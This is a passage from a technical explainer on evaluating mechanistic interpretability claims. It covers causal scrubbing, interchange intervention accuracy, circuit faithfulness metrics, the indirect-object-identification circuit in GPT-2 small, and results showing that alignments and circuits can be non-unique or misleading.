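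Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The interpretation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. This interpretation recovered 93% of the loss. Adding a claim about where the first two heads get their information lowered the recovered loss to 88%, and adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84%. With both claims, it was 72%. More specific interpretations permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

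The second subject was induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", the model should predict "ley". According to the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token before it. An induction head in the next layer then finds "ley", which is marked with "urs", and copies it. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, splits this account into claims about three vectors that the induction head uses. The query, which comes from the current position, should depend only on the current token. The key, which the head compares with the query, should depend only on the token before the key's position. The value, which the head copies, should depend only on the token at that position.

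Scrubbing according to one claim at a time recovered 51% for the query, 79% for the key and 90% for the value. Scrubbing according to all three at once recovered only 35%. The single tests recovered more because each left the other two vectors intact.

The researchers then revised the account in steps. Including the average effect of all the first-layer heads raised the joint score to 62%, and letting the head match on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed raised it to 91%, but left what those heads do largely unexplained. The researchers replaced this with the more specific claim that three of the heads behave as if they always attended to the current token, and accepted a lower score of 86%.

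All these scores concern a narrow part of the model's performance. The original model's loss was 0.160, and running the induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213, which served as the baseline. A score of 86% means the interpretation recovers that share of the 0.053 increase, on text that the researchers selected because induction was likely to help.

### What each test demands

Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on causal abstraction places DAS and causal scrubbing under the same theory, but an interpretation must meet different criteria to pass each test.

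A high IIA for one variable shows that the variable controls the output as predicted while everything else runs on the base input, but not where the rest of the output comes from. Suppose the adding network stores half of z in L1 and half in L2, but we still align w with L1 alone. Every swap of S1 at L3 succeeds because the base input supplies both halves of z. The IIA for S1 is therefore 100%, even though the interpretation is wrong about how z, a third of the input, reaches the output.

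To find the fault, we have to test the other parts too. If we swap w from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5], the predicted output is 4 + 6 = 10, but the network outputs 9.5 because L2 still holds half of the old z. We could also overwrite L2 and check that the output stays the same, or swap S1 and w together from two different sources. For the model with two match variables, Geiger and colleagues trained and tested DAS on a mixture of single and joint swaps.

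Causal scrubbing includes these checks automatically. Because the interpretation gives L2 no role, the method replaces L2 along with L1 and L3. This makes causal scrubbing a more direct test of sufficiency.

Causal scrubbing is more lenient than IIA in other ways. It tests whether inputs that share a variable's value are interchangeable, but not whether the high-level model gives the right value. An interpretation of the adding network that output twice the sum would group the inputs in the same way, so it would pass causal scrubbing. In IIA, it would fail every swap except those where the predicted sum was zero. An interpretation that treats every detail of the input as important everywhere allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. Loss recovered also compares two averages, so better predictions on some inputs can make up for worse ones on others,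 whereas IIA checks each swap separately.

How finely an interpretation divides the computation matters for both tests. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* considers a network that sorts a list by merge sort. Scrubbing can't distinguish merge sort from quicksort if the interpretation treats sorting as a single step, but it can reject an interpretation that breaks quicksort into several steps and assigns them to parts of the network. In the post itself, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested scrubbing on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It identified correct hypotheses and measured how wrong the others were, though they also found limitations.

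Both tests are limited by the inputs available. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one an activation represents. If an interpretation is very specific, there may be no other matching input to take activations from. Redwood gives the example of a claim about text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a surname after each, which probably only one document on the web would fit. An interchange intervention takes little more computation than one run on the source input and one on the base input, but the computation for causal scrubbing can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm follows every route separately.

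### Reading a middling score

Any IIA below 100% means the interpretation is not exactly right on the tested inputs, but it doesn't show what is wrong. In the adding network with z split in half, the IIA is 100% for S1 and 10% for w, since swapping w succeeds only when the base and source have the same third number. The average is 55%, but an interpretation with two slightly faulty variables could get the same score, as could one that was perfect on some kinds of input and useless on others.

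Geiger and colleagues formally interpret a score below 100% as how closely the high-level model approximates the network on average. They put more emphasis on ranking rival models, which is the safer use as long as the rivals are tested on the same swaps. In the equality task, scores of 0.99 against 0.52 are strong evidence about which variable the first layer contains. A score of 0.80 by itself would be much weaker evidence, and it would be no evidence if the high-level model predicted the same answer for 80% of the swaps.

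Loss recovered depends just as much on its baseline. For the parentheses network, Redwood set 0% at the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which was 4.30, and 100% at the original loss of 0.0003. The full interpretation's 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would give a loss of only 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is so high because it assigns very high probability to its wrong answers. The interpretation captures something real about the network, but "72% explained" would be a poor description of this result.

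An interpretation can also score high despite omissions. The parentheses interpretation scored 88% before it included the check on the first parenthesis, with no obvious sign that a check was missing. Redwood describes a worse case, in which a model uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppression only does harm. An interpretation that omits the suppression will exaggerate how much the rule contributes, and this can cancel the loss from other components it missed.

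A few months after publication, a member of the Redwood team wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and proposed judging an interpretation by whether it helps with some further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later called loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure available. He took the low scores as evidence that faithful explanations of realistic models were unattainable, and said they were part of the reason Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method had often given more encouraging results on very small models, and that published explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

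## How does isolating a circuit test sufficiency?

Causal scrubbing requires a claim about what each part of a network computes. Researchers who have identified a circuit but have no such claim can run a simpler test. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains.

### The faithfulness score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score the result as

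faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m measures the behaviour, usually as the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model.

Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3.5 and the fully ablated model by 0.5. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2.9 scores (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 4.1 scores 3.6 / 3.0 = 1.2. A score above 1 is also a mismatch, because the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, typically because it leaves out components that push towards "John". One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored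 3.48.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary measures. One rewards high scores, which suits a search for components that help with a task. The other penalises any distance from 1, and it is the better guide to sufficiency because it suits explaining everything the model does.

The ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. On one question, m was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the fully ablated model and 0.10 for the circuit, so the circuit scored more than 2. On another, ablating everything raised m from 0.17 to 0.39. The circuit had an m of 0.09 but scored above 1, because the numerator and denominator were both negative. Wu and Barez propose dividing the circuit's distance from the full model by the fully ablated model's distance from the full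 model, then subtracting the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. By this measure, the two circuits for "Mary" both score 0.8.

Researchers can also test necessity by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the same formula to what remains, so a perfect circuit scores 0. If removing a circuit leaves a preference for "Mary" of 0.8, the score is 0.1. If it leaves 2.0, the score is 0.5, which means the remaining components can produce half the behaviour. In the OR gate with both neurons at 1, R1 alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but removing R1 also leaves a score of 1 because R2 is still there.

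### The circuit for Mary and John

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the sentences about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. On sentences they generated from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

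The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Most of its 26 heads are needed only at particular words, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a word position.

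To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is correct but preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour. (This percentage treats m(∅) as zero.)

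However, the researchers left all the model's MLPs intact. These layers sit between the attention layers and process each word position separately. Ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore nearly sufficient only together with a large part of the model that the circuit doesn't explain.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria:

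- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the full model.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after researchers remove any set of the circuit's components, K, from both.
- **Minimality:** for every component, there is some set K whose removal makes that component matter.

Every head in the circuit met the minimality criterion, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness was a poor guide by itself. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the score of the correct name, came within 0.1 of the full model and matched it more closely than the larger circuit did. Only the completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

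Some evidence for the circuit doesn't depend on ablation. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit.

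### Why backups make completeness hard to test

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads, the backups, took over the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29 while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original activations, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that attention heads in models of many sizes and families show this kind of self-repair, though it is imperfect.

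A circuit that omits backup components can be faithful but incomplete, and the set K that exposes the omission is hard to find because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, their circuit stayed close to the full model each time and so looked complete. They then built sets one component at a time, choosing whichever component most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the completeness criterion badly.

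Because sampling is unreliable, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead measures completeness by removing the whole circuit. This takes little compute, but it tests only one of the possible sets K.

Backups are also difficult to identify in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Their method therefore ablates each head with and without the name movers present, and ranks heads by how much the ablation's effect grows when the name movers are absent. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

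They then compared how a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. With the main circuit alone, the two responses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut this to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit. But the method only finds backups for components the researcher has already chosen to remove.

Another check is to delete the circuit and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found almost nothing in any of them. This is evidence against compact backup circuits, but the search could still miss a backup spread over many connections.

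It is disputed whether backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights that were active all along. They vary the strength, λ, of the signal in an important component. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it does not distinguish between the two answers, and at −1 it takes its value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. They propose that the contribution of a later component r follows a straight line,

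E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −0.5, the component contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 1.5 when it is reversed. The component appears to compensate for the changed signal, although no new mechanism has become active.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads, though most of the data come from one true-or-false task. If the account is right, these heads belong in an explanation of the intact model as well as the broken one.

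### What happened when researchers tested published circuits?

A score of 87% doesn't tell us whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Each has a null hypothesis, which the researchers keep unless the data contradict it:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the chance that the circuit outperforms the full model is within 0.1 of one half.
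- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** for each connection, removing it changes the circuit's performance more than removing a connection from a randomly added path does, at least 90% of the time.

A circuit passes each of these tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues applied them to six circuits. Two came from small networks built by compiling a known program into the weights. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, one that completes variable names in Python documentation (Docstring), and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73 (Greater-Than).

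| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model was equivalent to the full model, and the two from GPT-2 small failed every test. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures, because a test with too little data will also fail to reject its null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, ignoring the size of the difference. A circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, while one that always scores very slightly below it would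 fail.

Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit does not outperform at least 90% of the random circuits, so a circuit passes if this hypothesis is rejected. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found something real. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit without making either less faithful.

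When the researchers replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing either of these circuits strangely did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead.

### The choice of ablation

A few months earlier, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had shown how much such choices matter. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Researchers must decide, among other things, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which values to substitute, and whether to ablate at every word or only some.

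Wang and colleagues' 87% came from one combination of these choices. Under other combinations, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and ablating at every word lowered it. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim ablated separate connections at specific words, and its median score was well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was likewise faithful on average but not on many individual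 prompts, and they recommended reporting worst cases as well as averages.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled network that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information and the network fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether we count working out the position as part of the task. When researchers used the same type of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three search methods tested found it exactly.

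Zero ablation can also reverse or amplify a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a component's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when its counterpart is false, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement pushes it past the value for "false", to λ = −3 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. Setting it to 0 on the false statement triples the original signal.

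Researchers have responded by reporting more than one number. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks on each circuit. Running several checks shows where they disagree, but researchers still have to decide which check to rely on.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

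A score that varies with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits, a circuit for acronyms, and ten networks that other researchers had trained to contain known mechanisms.

They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, measured how closely the circuit's probability distribution over answers matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score, Q, was the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, except for Greater-Than, where it was the share of completions with a valid later year. To compute Q, they always used resampling, which replaces signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. To compute F, they replaced those signals with resampled activations,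 averages or zeros.

Take two circuits of the same size, B and W, where B has the higher Q. The score misranks them if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Comparing circuits of equal size rules out the possibility that one does better simply because it includes more of the model.

Geng and colleagues made edited versions of a known circuit by swapping some of its parts for parts outside it. For Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits under resampling, but 53.4% under zero ablation, slightly worse than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

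They then compared circuits that four automated search methods had found for the four language-model tasks. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method and, in brackets, the average loss in Q when it did.

| Search method | Resampling | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
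| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

The misranking rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, overstate the problem. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points is a difference of only one or two prompts. A method that finds many similar circuits will also produce many near-ties, so its higher misranking rate doesn't mean that its circuits are worse. But among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points.

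Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts run under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model does.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged, and checked whether F now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. They tried up to 50 combinations of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same combination also worked on the held-out prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the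 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

These reversals show that the replaced signals can determine which circuit wins. They don't show that context distortion causes 96% of all misrankings, because the researchers chose persistent cases and had many attempts at each. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

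Q, the standard of comparison, also relies on resampling, so it is subject to the same distortion. When F uses resampling too, a misranking shows that a measure based on probabilities disagrees with one based on final answers, on different prompts. It doesn't show that F selected the wrong mechanism. When F uses zeros, some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the two kinds of ablation. The published Docstring circuit also scores only 34% on Q, which could be due to a fault in the circuit or in Q.

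The networks with known mechanisms provide a firmer test because we know which circuit is right. In one of them, the true circuit matched 99.9% of the full model's answers. Zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between this circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points, so it must usually have preferred the edited circuit. Resampling misranked 1.1% of the same comparisons, with an average loss of less than a tenth of a point. There is therefore a strong case against choosing circuits by zero ablation, but a weaker one against resampling. Strengthening the case against resampling would require a measure that doesn't itself replace the signals around a circuit.

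## Can an interpretation pass these tests and still be wrong?

An interpretation can get a perfect score on a well-designed test and still be wrong, because another interpretation that contradicts it may also get a perfect score. How easily this happens depends largely on how freely researchers can choose where to look for their variables.

### An alignment for any high-level model

DAS rotates a layer's activations and looks for variables along the new coordinates. The theory behind it allows any invertible function φ in place of the rotation. φ must be invertible so that researchers can translate the result of a swap back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with this much freedom, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any high-level model that solves it. Every interchange intervention then gives the output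 that the high-level model predicts.

The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, the network can reach every answer. For each one, some setting of the layer's activations makes it the clear top choice.
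4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the high-level variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers correctly on every ordinary input.

Sutter and colleagues consider the second and third assumptions the strongest. They prove that, if rounding is ignored, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

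The adding network shows why the theorem works. As before, L1 holds z, L3 holds x + y, and the output is L1 + L3. Suppose L2 holds 10x, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The layer now meets the second assumption, because its three values determine x, y and z. The rival high-level model first computes S2 = y + z and then adds x. If we take S2 = 11 from [4, 5, 6] and x = 1 from [1, 3, 5], it predicts 11 + 1 = 12.

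We can build a φ that makes the network match the interpretation. On ordinary inputs, φ can encode the whole input in every coordinate, so that [1, 3, 5] becomes (135, 135, 135) and [4, 5, 6] becomes (456, 456, 456). Each coordinate then determines the value of every high-level variable, so we can assign the first coordinate to S2.

Swapping S2 gives (456, 135, 135). No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. The rival predicts 12 from this combination, so we choose activations that make the network output 12, such as L1 = 5 and L3 = 7. φ must stay invertible, so we can't use the same activations twice, but we won't run out because L2 can take any value. We do the same for every other combination. In a deeper network, the proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry information forward.

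The resulting φ is a lookup table that already contains the rival's answers. The network contributes only the ability to produce each answer when given suitable activations.

The second assumption matters because if L2 held nothing, [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 5] would produce identical activations. S2 is 8 for the first and 7 for the second, so no alignment could make the rival correct on every swap. If a network discards information, we can rule out accounts of how it works that depend on that information.

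### What happened when researchers trained such alignments?

A lookup table might exist even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments and tested them on swaps that were not in the training data. Their non-linear alignments were reversible neural networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer is True if both pairs of objects match or neither does. With linear alignments, the variables for whether each pair matches could again be found in the early layers, but much less clearly in the third. With non-linear alignments, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the network stores the variables. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex alignment reached an IIA of over 80%.

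The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The model answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Non-linear alignments reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment was almost perfect from the start of training.

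These random models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the explanation is probably similar. The researchers swapped half of the coordinates at a time, and most swaps between different sentences create a combination that no sentence produces. The alignment can then translate that combination into activations that give the right name, even if the model could never have found that name itself.

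A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues is more worrying because they knew how the network had been trained to solve the task. The input has three pairs of objects, and the output should be True if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One high-level model checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and returns True if either is the case. The other checks the second pair separately from the other two. When the researchers trained a network to implement the first model, linear alignments gave that model a perfect IIA and the other about 75%, but non-linear alignments almost eliminated the difference. When they trained a network to implement the second model, linear alignments gave the first about 65%, and non-linear alignments gave both a perfect score.

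Simple memorisation of the training examples can't explain these results, since the alignments worked on unseen test data. But in the main IOI experiment, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear alignment remained perfect and the linear one still did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore helped detect a false interpretation that had passed the test on new sentences. The researchers reported this check for only one size of model, and it may not help when both rival interpretations describe a trained network, as in the task with three pairs.

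Trained alignments also can't do everything the theorem allows. In the equality task, none of them found a variable for the identity of the first object, although the network's activations appeared to preserve that identity. An alignment could fit more than 99% of its training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000, probably because it lacked the capacity to memorize so many.

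Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear alignments may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow powerful non-linear alignments, a high IIA may reflect the alignment more than the network. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify which alignments to allow.

### Can different circuits explain the same behaviour?

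Circuits aren't unique either, even though they have no alignment to train. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of toy networks, small enough for researchers to check every possible explanation, found multiple incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. This happened whether researchers began with a circuit or with a high-level model, and even when the networks were random.

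A simple sum shows how quickly the number of explanations can grow. Suppose six connections add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the score for the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the score is at least 7. Ten circuits reach 7 but would fall short if they lost any connection. Three of them, 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4, share no connections. Each is sufficient and minimal, but the full network uses all six connections and reaches 21.

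In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives in GPT-2. They looked for circuits, which they call sheaves, that could do a task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

For IOI, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was about twice what chance would produce. Across eight other tasks, the overlap between two accurate circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues describe all these overlaps, including the one for IOI, as close to chance.

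The researchers then ran 20 searches for IOI. The circuits contained 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in all 20. Still, random circuits of this size would almost certainly have had no connection common to all 20. Those 11 connections alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%.

The three connections form a chain from the input, through the first MLP and one attention head, to the output. In Wang and colleagues' original IOI circuit, this head is one of the heads that make the right name less likely. The smaller circuit keeps the information that the head copies but removes the information that determines where it attends. The head may therefore attend to all words equally, lowering the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way that explains little about how the full model normally does.

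Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is essential. Removing any one from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Cutting one link already breaks a chain, so the larger drop from removing two must involve other routes through the model. Removing all three from the IOI circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they barred new searches from using any of the three, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy. These restricted searches succeeded when the researchers treated the sentence patterns ABBA and BABA as separate tasks. But those tasks are easier because the right name always comes first in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit doesn't need to detect which name is repeated.

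How much the circuits disagree depends on what they must reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the circuits had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from using a weak criterion that many circuits can satisfy.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, similar to the sum above. If the contributions of many connections add up, there are so many possible subsets that some will have nearly the same total despite having few connections in common. The small difference in total can leave the model's answer unchanged if the model favours that answer over the next one by a large enough margin. They conclude that the circuits researchers find are real and causally relevant, but that each is only one of many ways to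 produce the behaviour. This is a good reason not to call a circuit "the" mechanism just because it is faithful and small.

### Can a swap work through an unused path?

The choice of direction can mislead researchers even when the alignment is linear. Sutter and colleagues summarise a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping part of a layer's activations can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the swap changes the output by activating a parallel path instead of directly controlling the variable researchers meant to change.

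Suppose a network has an input x and three neurons. N1 and N3 both equal x, and N2 is always 0. The output is 2 × N2 + N3, so N1 doesn't affect it, and it equals x on every ordinary input.

The three neurons have values (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. A researcher starts with the x = 1 values and swaps in the x = 5 value along the direction that combines N1 and N2 equally. This splits the difference of 4 in N1 evenly between N1 and N2, so the three values become (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if this direction carried x.

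The same thing happens for any base and source, so the IIA is 100%. Yet N1 has no effect on the output, N2 never varies on ordinary inputs, and N3, which determines the output on ordinary inputs, still holds its old value. Swapping N1 or N2 alone has no effect, which should make the researcher suspicious. If the researcher swaps the value along the direction and also sets N3 to its value from a third input, where x = 3, the output changes to 7, so the output still depends on N3 and not on the direction alone.

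Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method rather than fundamental flaws, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Geiger is an author of both papers. The disagreement is about what a successful swap means, not whether it changes the output. In this example, the combined direction controls the output while N3 stays at its base value. That might be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network, but the network does not use this direction to carry x from input to output.

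The effects of patching whole components can also be ambiguous. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) find that the effect researchers usually measure includes interactions with other components as well as the effect through the component itself. For example, if the output is A + 3AB, raising A from 0 to 1 adds 1 when B is 0 and 4 when B is 1. Crediting all 4 to A would hide the fact that 3 of it depends on B.

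### Can an interpretation be right on every allowed input but wrong about the cause?

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a problem that can arise even with a simple alignment and ordinary directions. In its example, a network has two inputs, X1 and X2, but only X1 affects the output, through an intermediate variable X3. The only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

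The high-level model is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines the output. The natural alignment pairs Y1 with X1 and Y2 with X3. The post instead pairs Y1 with X2, which has no effect on the output, yet all the predictions are still correct. On the input (0, 0), for instance, setting Y2 to 1 in the model gives an output of 1, and so does setting X3 to 1 in the network. The interpretation therefore meets the post's definition of a causal abstraction even though Y1 is paired with the wrong variable. The error appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

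One commenter replied that any interpretation depends on assumptions about the inputs, because we can always construct another network that behaves identically on all the tested inputs but differently on a new one. The post's author agreed, but said the main point was that the interpretation already misrepresents how the network works on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that the failure on (1, 0) only reveals this mistake.

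Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that usually work but have rare exceptions. Such an explanation should state its conditions, here that X1 = X2. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

I think we need to separate two claims here.

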